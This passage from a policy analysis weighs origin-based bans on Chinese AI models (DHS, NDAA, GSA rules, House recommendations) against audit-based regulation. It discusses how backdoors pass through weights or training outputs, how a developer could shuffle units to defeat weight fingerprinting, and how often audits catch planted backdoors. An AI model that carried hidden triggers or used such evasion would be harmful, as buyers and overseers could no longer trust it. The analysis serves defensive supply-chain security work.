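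Nvidia also had MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder fix real software bugs and trained Nemotron on records of their work. In Booz Allen's test, Qwen3-Coder's code got much worse when it was written for American agencies. Nvidia filtered the records for signs of bad practice, such as leftover debugging commands, endless editing cycles and failure to run tests. None of the checks it lists looks for security flaws in the finished code.

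In its documentation for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model released in August, Nvidia (2026) reports that some teacher models occasionally produced text that favored particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. Nvidia removed those examples by searching for keywords and patterns, a method that can catch slogans but will not find a subtly flawed program.

Two of the datasets behind Nemotron 3.5 Lightning contain about 806 billion tokens of web text that a Qwen model rewrote or translated, in one case together with a Mistral model. Nvidia trained Nemotron on more than 20 trillion tokens, so if it used each dataset once, the two made up roughly 4% of the pretraining text. Chinese models also influenced which answers Nemotron learned from. For some conversations, Nvidia generated four candidate answers with GLM-5 and had a grading model choose the best. The grader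 is called Qwen3-Nemotron, which indicates that it began as a Qwen model.

An outputs rule would therefore exclude Nvidia's most capable open-weight models, which are among the main American alternatives to Chinese ones. It might exclude many more, but nobody outside the companies can tell, because the leading American developers keep their training data secret. We know about Nemotron's teacher models because Nvidia published a list of them. A government that enforced an outputs rule from public evidence would penalise Nvidia for its openness and admit competitors that may have done the same without disclosing it.

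The security case for an outputs rule is also weaker than the case for a weights rule. Copying a model's weights copies any backdoor in them, even one that never activates, but training a new model on the old one's answers would normally pass on a backdoor only if its trigger appeared in the questions. Few of the public bug reports that Qwen3-Coder worked on are likely to have mentioned an American government agency, for example. A general tendency could be passed on without a trigger, because it can affect ordinary answers, as the biases in DeepSeek's Llama-based model suggest. In the *Homeopathic Learning* experiment with the user called Michael, lists of numbers did carry a hidden trait, but only to a second copy of the same model, and Nemotron is not a copy of Qwen.

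A cautious government therefore has a principled reason to exclude models built from an adversary state's model weights, but not models trained only on such a model's outputs. The risk is much lower in the second case, so the objection that consistency requires excluding both is unconvincing.

The House Homeland Security Committee report finds that Chinese models also depend on American ones, with much of China's apparent progress resting on capabilities taken from them. If China adopted an outputs rule against American models, it might therefore exclude its own. The committees recommend giving developers of American open-weight models lawful access to the leading American models for training. This could reduce the need for Chinese teacher models, but it would not change any model that has already learned from them.

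### Rules that count every component

The US government once came close to adopting a components rule. Early in 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the federal government, circulated a draft contract clause that required "American AI Systems". GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined these as systems developed and produced in the United States. The draft also barred any AI component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. The ban went beyond adversary states and would have excluded a French model or a Canadian software library. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected.

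In June the agency replaced the ban with a preference for American systems, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The preference allows incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research.

Without such exceptions, a components rule would exclude nearly every modern model, even if it covered only adversary states. Nvidia's engineers monitored the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra with a measure of imbalance from a DeepSeek paper. A strict reading would count that as a Chinese contribution, although a published formula cannot be used for spying and Nvidia could check all of it. Counting contributors by nationality would exclude still more models, since Chinese researchers work in many American laboratories. Most of the exclusions that a components rule added to a weights rule would have little to do with sabotage.

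### How much use a developer rule would disrupt

Even a developer rule would affect a lot of current use. OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection, publishes how many tokens each model processes. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports a total of 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026. The nine most used models were six Chinese models, which together processed 111 trillion tokens, and three American models, which processed 19 trillion.

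Those two figures appear to cover only the top nine models, which leaves about 80 trillion tokens for models whose country of origin isn't stated. So the Chinese share was at least 53%, and the American share was between 9% and 47%. One DeepSeek model accounted for 31% of all tokens.

Chinese models averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 and exceeded 30% every week from early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. They took a lasting lead around March 19 and reached nearly two thirds of traffic in July, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a French analysis of a year of the platform's data. Low prices probably explain more of the rise than free access does, since free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic. An OpenRouter employee said that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less to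 run.

These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they are not market shares. They leave out what customers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, what passes through the big cloud companies and what companies run on their own machines. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, which probably makes them more sensitive to price than most. Tokens measure volume, so a cheap model that sorts millions of messages can rank above an expensive one that does more valuable work.

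DoorDash divides its work in a similar way. It has approved 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* reports that its code review system gives simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder tasks to an American model. The company found this arrangement better and cheaper than the one it replaced. A developer rule would exclude Kimi K2.6. DoorDash could still review its code, but it would have to pay more or find another open model.

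People disagree about whether a good substitute exists. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights. Nvidia found that it was about as accurate as GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5, and that it generated text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast. Nvidia also released the base model, much of the training data and the training recipe. Since June, a company in Cursor's position has therefore had a serious American option that did not exist when Cursor chose Kimi. Other options include gpt-oss-120b and France's Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights.

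Yet the House committees concluded in November that the United States still lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted. Both assessments can be right, because Nvidia ran its own comparison, against models that Moonshot and Z.ai replaced with stronger ones within weeks. Companies that chose Nemotron would give up some ability or pay somewhat more, but they would still have a model.

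### Countries that distrust both Washington and Beijing

An origin rule would be much more restrictive for a government that regards both the United States and China as possible adversaries. The nine most used models on OpenRouter that week all came from those two countries. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, had 0.6% of the platform's traffic over the year to the summer of 2026. A developer rule that excluded American and Chinese companies would leave such a government with Mistral, some smaller developers and any models it could build itself.

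Some countries are trying to build their own models. Two European projects, one Italian and one for German and English, call their models sovereign. But *EngGPT2* (2026), the Italian paper, describes training on an Nvidia dataset that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models helped generate. The dataset's terms require anyone who distributes a model trained on it to follow terms from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. The mathematical part of the same dataset supplied 4.1% of the training text in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). An outputs rule aimed at both powers would therefore exclude both models, which Europeans built to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers.

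The word "sovereign" still means something. A government that holds the weights and runs them at home doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using the model, and no foreign company receives its data. Those benefits come from controlling the model, whatever it was built from, so a country that downloads a Chinese or American open-weight model can also get some of them. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such measures would affect future releases more than copies already downloaded.

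China has warned about American models and about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A third country has reason to treat both American and Chinese warnings with caution, because each government would like customers to buy from its own companies. But the worry is reasonable on both sides. Claude Code can run commands on a programmer's computer, while the model that directs it stays on servers the customer doesn't control. A Chinese official could object to that for the same reasons the Commerce Department gave about Kaspersky, and could add that American agencies have a documented history of tampering with exports.

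American researchers can download Kimi K3 and examine it for as long as they like, but Chinese researchers cannot download Claude. A government that trusts neither country therefore has a reason to choose open-weight models, whichever country publishes them, and test them thoroughly. Judging models by their audit results is likely to appeal more to Indonesia than to the United States. An American agency can exclude every Chinese model and still choose among the world's best, while Indonesia would lose nearly all of the best models if it excluded both Chinese and American ones.

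### Establishing where a model came from

A weights rule depends on reliable evidence of which weights a developer started from. Cursor's base became known because its engineers left the word "kimi" in a label. Fynn's advice was to "at least rename the model ID", which a company that wanted to hide its base would do.

Model fingerprinting tries to recognise a model's ancestry from the model itself. If an investigator has both sets of weights, the simplest method treats matching layers as two long lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes their similarity,

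⟨*a*, *b*⟩ / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |*a*| is the length of the list as a vector. Models trained from different random starting points usually score close to 0. A lightly tuned copy scores close to 1, because tuning moves each weight only a little.

A dishonest developer can defeat the simple comparison. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so the developer can shuffle them and move their connections to match. The model then gives the same answers but no longer lines up with the original. More careful methods try to match the units before comparing the models. Heavy retraining also lowers the similarity score, and no sharp point separates a descendant from a new model.

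The greater difficulty is that Cursor's customers never receive Composer's weights, so they can only study its answers. A developer can prepare for this by training its own model to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase, then trying the phrase on suspected copies. However, further tuning may erase the reply, and a buyer who doesn't know the phrase can't run the test. General similarities of style are weaker evidence, because two models may resemble each other after learning from the same third model. Fingerprinting is also poorly suited to enforcing an outputs rule, because a model trained only on Qwen's answers contains none of Qwen's weights.

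Developers can also declare a model's ancestry themselves by tagging it on Hugging Face with the name of its base model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used these tags to trace 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, mostly for reasons unrelated to nationality. They found 419 tuned descendants and over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face that used flagged models. One small sentiment classifier had 24 descendants, and 449 code repositories referred to it. The true numbers are probably higher, since tags reveal only the descendants that someone chose to label.

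In the same study, none of the recurring patterns in how programmers load flagged models included a check of the model's provenance. Programmers usually relied on their tools' default settings, and some turned off protections. Better labels would achieve little if the software used to load models did not check them.

A digital signature makes such a declaration harder to forge. The developer signs a statement that the model with one hash came from the base model with another. Anyone can then confirm who signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. But they can't confirm from the signature that the statement is true, and Anysphere could have signed a record of Composer 2 that left out Kimi.

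A second signature from someone with independent knowledge would help. Fireworks hosted Kimi K2.5 for Cursor's reinforcement learning, so it could confirm which model the training started from. If a developer trains on its own machines, there is no outside host to confirm this.

Under the revised GSA clause, a contractor could prove compliance with attestations from its suppliers and would not have to disclose weights, source code or trade secrets (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Without the weights, the agency could not run the comparison that would reveal a false attestation, so it would have to rely on the supplier's word.

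A more ambitious proposal, an AI bill of materials, would list what a model is built from, including its base model, datasets and supporting software, much as software companies already list the components in their programs. The House chairmen's 12 recommendations include it, along with a standard for where companies get their models, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

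Nvidia's documentation for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is already close to such a list, but it has gaps. Nvidia bought some of the data from outside vendors, and for several of those datasets it lists the generating model as "Undisclosed". Another dataset's name attributes it to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but a separate column shows that it began as conversations generated with DeepSeek V3.2. A bill of materials that recorded only the last step would have made that data look American.

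A complete bill of materials would also have to list what each component was made from. Nvidia can list DeepSeek as a teacher model but not DeepSeek's training data, which DeepSeek withholds. A bill of materials could therefore support a weights rule fairly well, because most models have at most a short chain of base models. It could support an outputs rule only as far back as the first developer that kept no records or would not share them.

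### Whether the claim about nearly all models holds

For an American buyer, the claim is wrong about both a developer rule and a weights rule. Both rules would exclude many of the cheapest and most popular models, and a weights rule would also exclude some American products. But neither would exclude Nvidia's open models or, so far as anyone knows, the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The chairmen's proposals concern models that Chinese companies developed, and perhaps models derived directly from them, so this objection does not defeat the proposals.

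The claim is correct for a components rule, although the only American agency that drafted a similar rule abandoned it within months. It is unproven for an outputs rule, which would certainly exclude Nemotron. Whether an outputs rule would exclude most recent models or only a few depends on training data that their developers have not published.

The claim is strongest outside the United States and China, because a government that distrusts both countries would lose nearly all the leading models even under the narrowest definition.

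A better objection from supporters of the empirical position is that nobody can reliably enforce a weights rule against a developer that hides its base model and keeps its weights private. This is a problem for the precautionary position, because a developer rule is enforceable but would allow a Chinese model that an American company offers under a new name. The chairmen cite such renaming as a reason to act early.

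## Laws and proposals that judge models by origin or by testing

The American government already keeps some Chinese models off its own computers. Its rules exclude models by naming a developer or a group of countries, whether or not the models have failed a test. The table compares the three main rules in force with the bill that would go furthest.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers exclusion | Test of the model needed? | Exceptions |
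|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Federal executive agencies | A developer based in, partly owned from or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | No | Research, testing, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, critical missions |
| Homeland Security's DeepSeek order | Civilian agencies and their contractors | A link to DeepSeek | No | Written request, with a "compelling justification" |
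| Defence act for 2026, Section 1532 | The Pentagon and its contractors | A link to DeepSeek, its parent company or one of the four countries | No | Waivers, case by case |
| Defence act for 2026, Section 6604 | Intelligence agencies and their contractors | Use of the DeepSeek application | No | National security and research |

### The No Adversarial AI Act

Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

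The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council 60 days to list all AI that a foreign adversary produces or develops. The Council is a group of agencies that looks for supply-chain risks in federal purchasing. The White House budget office would publish the list, and the Council would update it at least every 180 days. A model would come off the list only if its owner certified that no foreign adversary made it and the Council agreed, so passing every CAISI test would not be enough.

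The bill is softer than its title suggests. Agency heads must "review and consider" listed AI for exclusion and removal, which could allow an agency to keep a product after considering it. But the bill also sets out four exceptions, which would hardly be necessary if agencies were free to keep any product. An agency head who notifies the budget office and two committees of Congress can approve an exception for scientific research, for evaluation and testing, for counterterrorism or counterintelligence, or to protect a critical mission. Government testers would need the testing exception to continue examining Chinese models.

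A company counts as a foreign adversary entity if it is domiciled, headquartered or has its main place of business in one of the four countries, or if it is organized under their laws. It also counts if investors from those countries together own at least 20% of it, or if any of these parties directs or controls it. A startup in Singapore could therefore qualify because of its shareholders, wherever it trained its model.

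The drafting leaves a gap, however, because the list covers AI made by a "foreign adversary", which the bill defines as the countries themselves. Private companies fall only under a separate term for entities. On a literal reading, the list might include only models built by a government, and Moonshot could certify that it is a private firm. The sponsors clearly meant to cover companies like Moonshot, and it would help if they said so explicitly. The bill also does not mention models that someone else builds from a listed one, so it is a rule about developers and would probably not cover Cursor's Composer 2.

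### The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acted against DeepSeek without the bill, using the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of the 2017 directive against Kaspersky. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains how the act works. The Council recommends excluding a supplier and gives it 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier has 60 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. The procedure does not depend on the supplier's country, and the first order under the act, in September 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from the intelligence agencies'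 systems.

Accounts of the DeepSeek order differ on its date. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to June 26, 2026. July 24 is the better date because the signed order, reproduced in the Federal Register notice, gives it as the original release date. DHS filed the notice on October 19, 87 days later (EconoTimes, *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date*, 2026), and the Federal Register published it the next day.

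Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order's reasons at length, and most of them concern DeepSeek's own online service and app. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services broad access to private companies' infrastructure. Users give personal information when they open an account, and the service may track them by the digital fingerprint of their devices. Prompts from federal employees or contractors could carry sensitive data to China and give Beijing "actionable intelligence". These are good reasons not to let officials use the DeepSeek app, but they don't apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own machines.

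The order says much less about the weights. It warns that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the research it cites found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) also reports. Flaws in the app are poor evidence about the security of the weights, which an agency can run without it. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds that DHS worried about inaccurate, biased or harmful output, which does come from the weights. CAISI's hijacking results for DeepSeek would have supported the order's warning about the models' security better than the iPhone research.

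The Council does not publish its recommendations, so it may have had better evidence about the weights than DHS made public. The public order reports no confirmed breach. CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy concerns would also apply to American models, and that the order names no other Chinese developer. This order therefore leaves agencies free to buy from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which are subject to the same Chinese laws.

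The order's DeepSeek provision is nevertheless very broad. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's own products and also "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That covers a help-desk program that passes questions to a DeepSeek model, and almost certainly another company's model built on DeepSeek's weights. The phrase could arguably also cover Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, because DeepSeek models supplied some of its training data, or an ordinary program whose author had a DeepSeek model write some of the code. DHS probably did not mean to remove Nvidia's models from government computers, but if it didn't, it should specify what the phrase excludes.

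Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says that standard clauses in many civilian contracts require contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used anything the order covers. They must report what they find within three business days. Some contractors will be unable to answer with confidence, because products can contain models that customers don't know about. Composer 2's customers, for example, did not know that it contained Kimi.

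An agency that wants to keep a product must apply in writing. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the request must, among other things, name the product, give a reason for keeping it, such as its importance to a critical mission, and explain how the agency will reduce the risk. Agencies can also ask for more time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides on the requests.

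These requests were due within 60 days of the order's issue. Counted from July 24, the deadline passed on September 22, four weeks before the notice appeared. By that count, an agency that first learns from a contractor's later report that one of its products contains DeepSeek would be too late to make a request. The notice does not explain how DHS counts the 60 days, so officials may be able to interpret the deadline generously. The secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that.

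### Rules for the military and intelligence agencies

The civilian order does not cover national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek under the same act. Those orders give no reasons and, unlike the civilian order, do not extend to products that others developed using DeepSeek.

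The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, had already begun blocking DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. In December 2025, Congress passed a much wider ban as part of the defence authorization act for 2026, the annual law that sets military policy.

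Section 1532 of that act is the closest thing in force to a general origin rule for AI. It names DeepSeek and its parent company, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the section also bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from companies based in any of the four countries or subject to foreign influence or control. Contractors may not use it either, and Freshfields notes that they therefore have to investigate who owns an AI supplier as well as where it is.

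The definition also covers companies on certain government lists, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it considers tied to China's military (Holland & Knight, 2026). Whether Section 1532 relies on that list makes little difference to either company, because both are based in China.

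The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists the permitted grounds as research, national security analysis and critical missions. A good audit result is not a permitted ground, although an official requesting a waiver could presumably cite one to show that the risk was small.

Section 6604 applies to the intelligence agencies and is much narrower. It required the Director of National Intelligence to write standards within 60 days for removing the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service, from those agencies' national security systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* reproduces the text, which does not mention models or weights, so it might not cover an analyst running DeepSeek's weights on an isolated computer. The director's separate order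 against DeepSeek's products and services probably does.

Section 1533 of the same act also sets up a Pentagon team to assess AI models, according to Legis1, and Section 1513 orders security standards for AI that will become terms in procurement contracts, according to Lawfare. So Congress wanted the Pentagon to exclude Chinese models without testing them and to hold the remaining suppliers to a standard. This policy is coherent if origin is a minimum condition for selling to the Pentagon and testing is a further one. Under it, no test result can make a Chinese developer eligible.

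Next year's defence act could change these rules. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026.

### The supply-chain-risk label and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would designate an American company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk to national security. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes a dispute over contract terms in which Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the planned designation.

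National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* identified two laws that the government appeared to rely on. One lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from its own contracts, and the other is the 2018 act that DHS later used against DeepSeek. Anthropic sued. One court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, but an appeals court upheld another, which lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

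The label is plainly no longer tied to foreign origin, since Anthropic is American and Acronis is Swiss. In Anthropic's case, it is also no longer tied to the fear of tampering. Harris and Cho describe a dispute over what the Pentagon could do with Claude, which a search for backdoors would not have settled. The Pentagon's best reply is that a supplier that forbids some uses might refuse service in a crisis, and denial of service is a real supply-chain risk. But that risk was visible in the contract terms, whereas a buyer worried about DeepSeek's weights fears something that nobody has declared.

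The military's conduct suggests that it did not regard Claude as compromised. In mid-July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, but about a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* reports that the National Security Agency meanwhile kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in American military networks. The agency would be unlikely to do this if it suspected sabotage.

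None of this weakens the case against DeepSeek, which has to be judged on its own evidence. It does mean that a company should read the reasons for a designation before treating it as a security finding. Foreign buyers have a further reason for caution, because the US government can restrict an American model they depend on at short notice. The Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models on June 12 and lifted them on June 30.

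### The recommendations of the House committees

The 12 recommendations in the House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report are not binding, and would need new laws or agencies willing to adopt them. They fall into five groups: building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction of American models' capabilities, and setting lasting rules with allies.

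The chairmen want two measures that would exclude Chinese models because of their origin, whatever tests of a particular model find. The first would keep them out of federal systems, treating every Chinese developer as DHS has treated one. The second would keep them out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It would reach private companies such as power utilities, which federal purchasing rules don't cover unless they are also government contractors. Its effect would depend largely on what counts as a sensitive function. A utility might use a Chinese model to control equipment, write the control software or answer customers' letters, and the case for exclusion is far weaker for the letters.

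For the rest of the economy, the chairmen prefer information and competition to bans, so they favor the AI bill of materials and help for American open-weight developers. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigators asked whether American policy did enough to keep companies from having to choose between expensive proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If a good American substitute existed, an origin rule would cost much less, and many companies might switch without being required to.

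Some of the dangers in the report call for other remedies. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen present this as an early warning. But a rule about what American companies may use would not stop a similar attack in the United States, because the attacker chooses the model and the victims don't have to install anything Chinese. Sharing information about such tools, which the chairmen also recommend, might help.

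The report's warning about Z.ai's newest model has the same limit. An American developer found that the model could build complete hacking tools by itself, about as well as an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. Anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That is a strong reason to test open-weight models early and repair vulnerable software, but it is little evidence of whether the model would act against a company that uses it.

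### Commerce's powers and the connected-vehicles rule

The Commerce Department has the broadest existing power over private use. In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to the supply chain for information and communications technology. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026) records its renewal in May 2026. The emergency allows Commerce to prohibit transactions involving technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. Commerce used this power to ban Kaspersky's software for private customers.

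The Kaspersky case is a template for acting against one company. Remler, in Just Security, describes a second template, the connected-vehicle rule that Commerce issued in January 2025. The rule bans a category of technology from any supplier subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. It covers the systems that connect a car to outside networks and the software that lets it drive itself. It binds importers and carmakers, who must declare that their vehicles comply. The software bans begin with model year 2027 and the connectivity hardware ban with model year 2030. Commerce can authorise exceptions.

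Remler suggests that such a rule, applied to AI, could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese developers' services. It would therefore cover the cloud companies through which many businesses use these models. It would be much harder to enforce against a company that had already downloaded the weights and ran them on its own machines.

If officials copied the vehicle rule for AI models, they would have to change two of its exemptions. The first covers most open-source software, which the rule defines by whether people can read, modify and share the complete source code. Kimi K3's weights would not clearly qualify, because anyone can download them but nobody can read them as source code. The second covers software finished before March 17, 2026, provided that no Chinese or Russian company maintains or alters it afterwards. That condition guards against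 harmful updates from a supplier, and downloaded weights would meet it. But a backdoor introduced during training would already be in the finished file, so the exemption would let in the kind of compromise that the precautionary side considers hardest to find.

### Making test results decide

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes replacing all this with one set of tests for every model that enters the American market, whatever its origin. Unlike the purchasing rules, these tests would apply to American developers and protect private customers as well as agencies.

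American law has no obvious way to require all AI models to pass safety tests regardless of origin. The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers cover only technology from foreign adversaries, so it cannot use them to block an unsafe model made by OpenAI or Anthropic. NIST can write testing standards for all developers but cannot make them binding. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, which would need to specify what happens when a model fails after people have downloaded its weights.

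The Pentagon already holds suppliers to account for their models' outputs in one area. Guidance of October 20, 2026 carries out an executive order requiring the government's language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Contractors may have to supply documentation about a model, and they have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its answers appear to break the rules. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that these are material terms, so failing to correct a violation can have contractual consequences. A procurement contract can therefore depend on how a model behaves, but only on behaviour that somebody notices, and a rare backdoor could go unnoticed for the life of the contract.

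Remler proposes moving gradually toward binding rules, starting with better testing. He recalls that when he led AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results were held up for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 took days. He estimates that regular evaluations would cost $60 million a year, and he wants standing joint tests with allies, partly because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss them as American protectionism.

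The standards would begin as voluntary guidance. Remler cites as precedent a NIST publication on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, which started as guidance and is now a condition of defence contracts. He expects cloud providers to adopt the AI standards first, because large customers and their auditors would ask for them. Those customers currently get little assurance. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model specifically, DeepSeek-R1, and its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate models that Microsoft does not sell directly.

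Remler's plan treats countries alike until its last step, when the Commerce Department would turn test results into restrictions. If a Chinese model and an American one failed the same test, Commerce could bar American firms from hosting the Chinese model but could not impose a comparable restriction on the American one. Commerce could also ban a Chinese developer whose model had passed, just as it banned Kaspersky because of Russia's power over the company, regardless of how well the software worked. The tests would make a restriction more credible and easier to defend in court, but Commerce's legal authority to impose one doesn't depend on them.

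If a Chinese model met the standards, Remler would consider it safe, as he would any other model, while the House chairmen would presumably still keep it out of federal systems. Remler avoids this conflict for now by predicting that no Chinese model would come close, but CAISI's results make that less certain than it was in 2025. GLM-5.2 did well against known hijacking attacks but badly on safeguards against misuse, so whether it passed could depend on whether a standard averaged those results or left one out.

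Backdoors are harder for any of these plans to address, since CAISI has not yet reported searching for one in a Chinese model. A standard could require such a search and specify the method. It should also state how many planted backdoors that method catches in models of similar size, because otherwise a pass would seem more reassuring than it is.

### South Korea, the European Union and China

Other governments have mostly acted against DeepSeek's online service. In February 2025, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on government computers over concerns about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The measure was much narrower than the American order and better suited to its purpose, because blocking the service stops data from going to China without requiring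 officials to trace every product built with DeepSeek.

China comes closest to making market access conditional on a test, through a content review that applies to both domestic and foreign models. But the review covers political content, so a foreign buyer can't learn anything about sabotage from a Chinese approval, though it may learn something about censorship.

The European Union's AI Act also applies to developers wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The European Commission can examine a model itself and order it off the market if the developer does not deal with a serious risk, but developers do most of the testing. Relying on their tests can work for dangers they also want to avoid, such as a model that helps criminals. However, a developer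 that had planted a backdoor would be unlikely to report it.

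## How origin and audit results can be combined in one decision

The laws and proposals described so far mostly base the decision on either origin or test results alone. A company choosing a model usually knows something about both and can use probability theory to weigh them together. The calculation also shows which numbers the two sides would have to agree on.

### How a clean audit changes the probability of compromise

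Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It starts from a prior, which here is the probability that a model is compromised before anyone audits it. Origin affects the prior, as does anything else the buyer knows about the developer's conduct and incentives. How far the audit should change that probability depends on its detection rate, *d*, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. If the prior is *p* and the audit finds nothing, the probability of compromise becomes

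*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose, using invented figures, that the prior is 1% and that an audit catches 60% of compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 are compromised, and the audit misses 40 of them. It passes 9,405 of the 9,900 clean ones. So 40 of the 9,445 models that pass are compromised, or about 0.42%. If the prior is 0.01%, passing the same audit lowers the probability of compromise to about 0.004%.

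| Prior | After a clean audit | After the audit flags the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42% | 10.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.12% |

A clean audit cuts the risk by a little more than half, whatever prior the buyer starts with. If two models from different sources both pass, the one with the higher prior is still about 100 times as likely to be compromised.

If an audit's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, a clean result doesn't change the probability that the model is compromised. For example, if a scanner flags 5% of compromised models and 5% of clean ones, a model with a 1% prior probability of being compromised still has a 1% probability after passing. Testing with ordinary prompts is almost as uninformative when a compromised model's trigger is very rare, because the prompts are unlikely to contain it.

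### When origin should outweigh the audit

In this example, a low-prior model that the audit flagged has a 0.12% chance of being compromised. A high-prior model that passed has a 0.42% chance, so origin outweighs the audit result.

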